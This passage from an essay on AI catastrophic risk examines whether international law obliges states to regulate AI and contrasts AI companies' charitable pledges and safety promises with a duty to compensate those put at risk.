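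Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already gives states a duty to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against harm that could be irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law and think that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act. In their view, existing rules, including the EU's, don't directly address this risk.

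If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government can't use expert disagreement about the probability as an excuse. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and few governments are likely to accept that they are already breaking the law. It is also unclear whether a state owes the duty to foreigners. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states should make sure companies on their territory respect the right to life of people abroad, where the effect is direct and reasonably foreseeable. That would cover the farmer in Malawi. However, the committee's comments on the treaty aren't binding, and the United States has long denied that the treaty protects people outside its territory. Even on the most favourable reading, the duty would let her demand protection from the US government, not compensation from OpenAI.

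### What the companies have pledged

The largest sums on offer are gifts. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. That is about $3 for each person alive. If a life is valued at $1 million, $3 would compensate a person for a three-in-a-million risk of death. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

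These pledges could do a great deal of good, and the money for resilience is close to what a duty of repair would require. But a donor chooses who gets the money and how much, and can usually change his mind, whereas a debtor has to pay the people he owes even if he would rather fund something else. A developer could turn part of its giving into repair by saying that it owes the money for the risk it has imposed and letting someone else decide how to spend it.

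The companies' other promises mostly concern prevention. Anthropic promises to slow down "as much as necessary", but the company decides how much that is. Six companies agreed under the White House accord to hire external auditors, who could also provide some of the disclosure that people at risk are due, if they are free to publish what they find.
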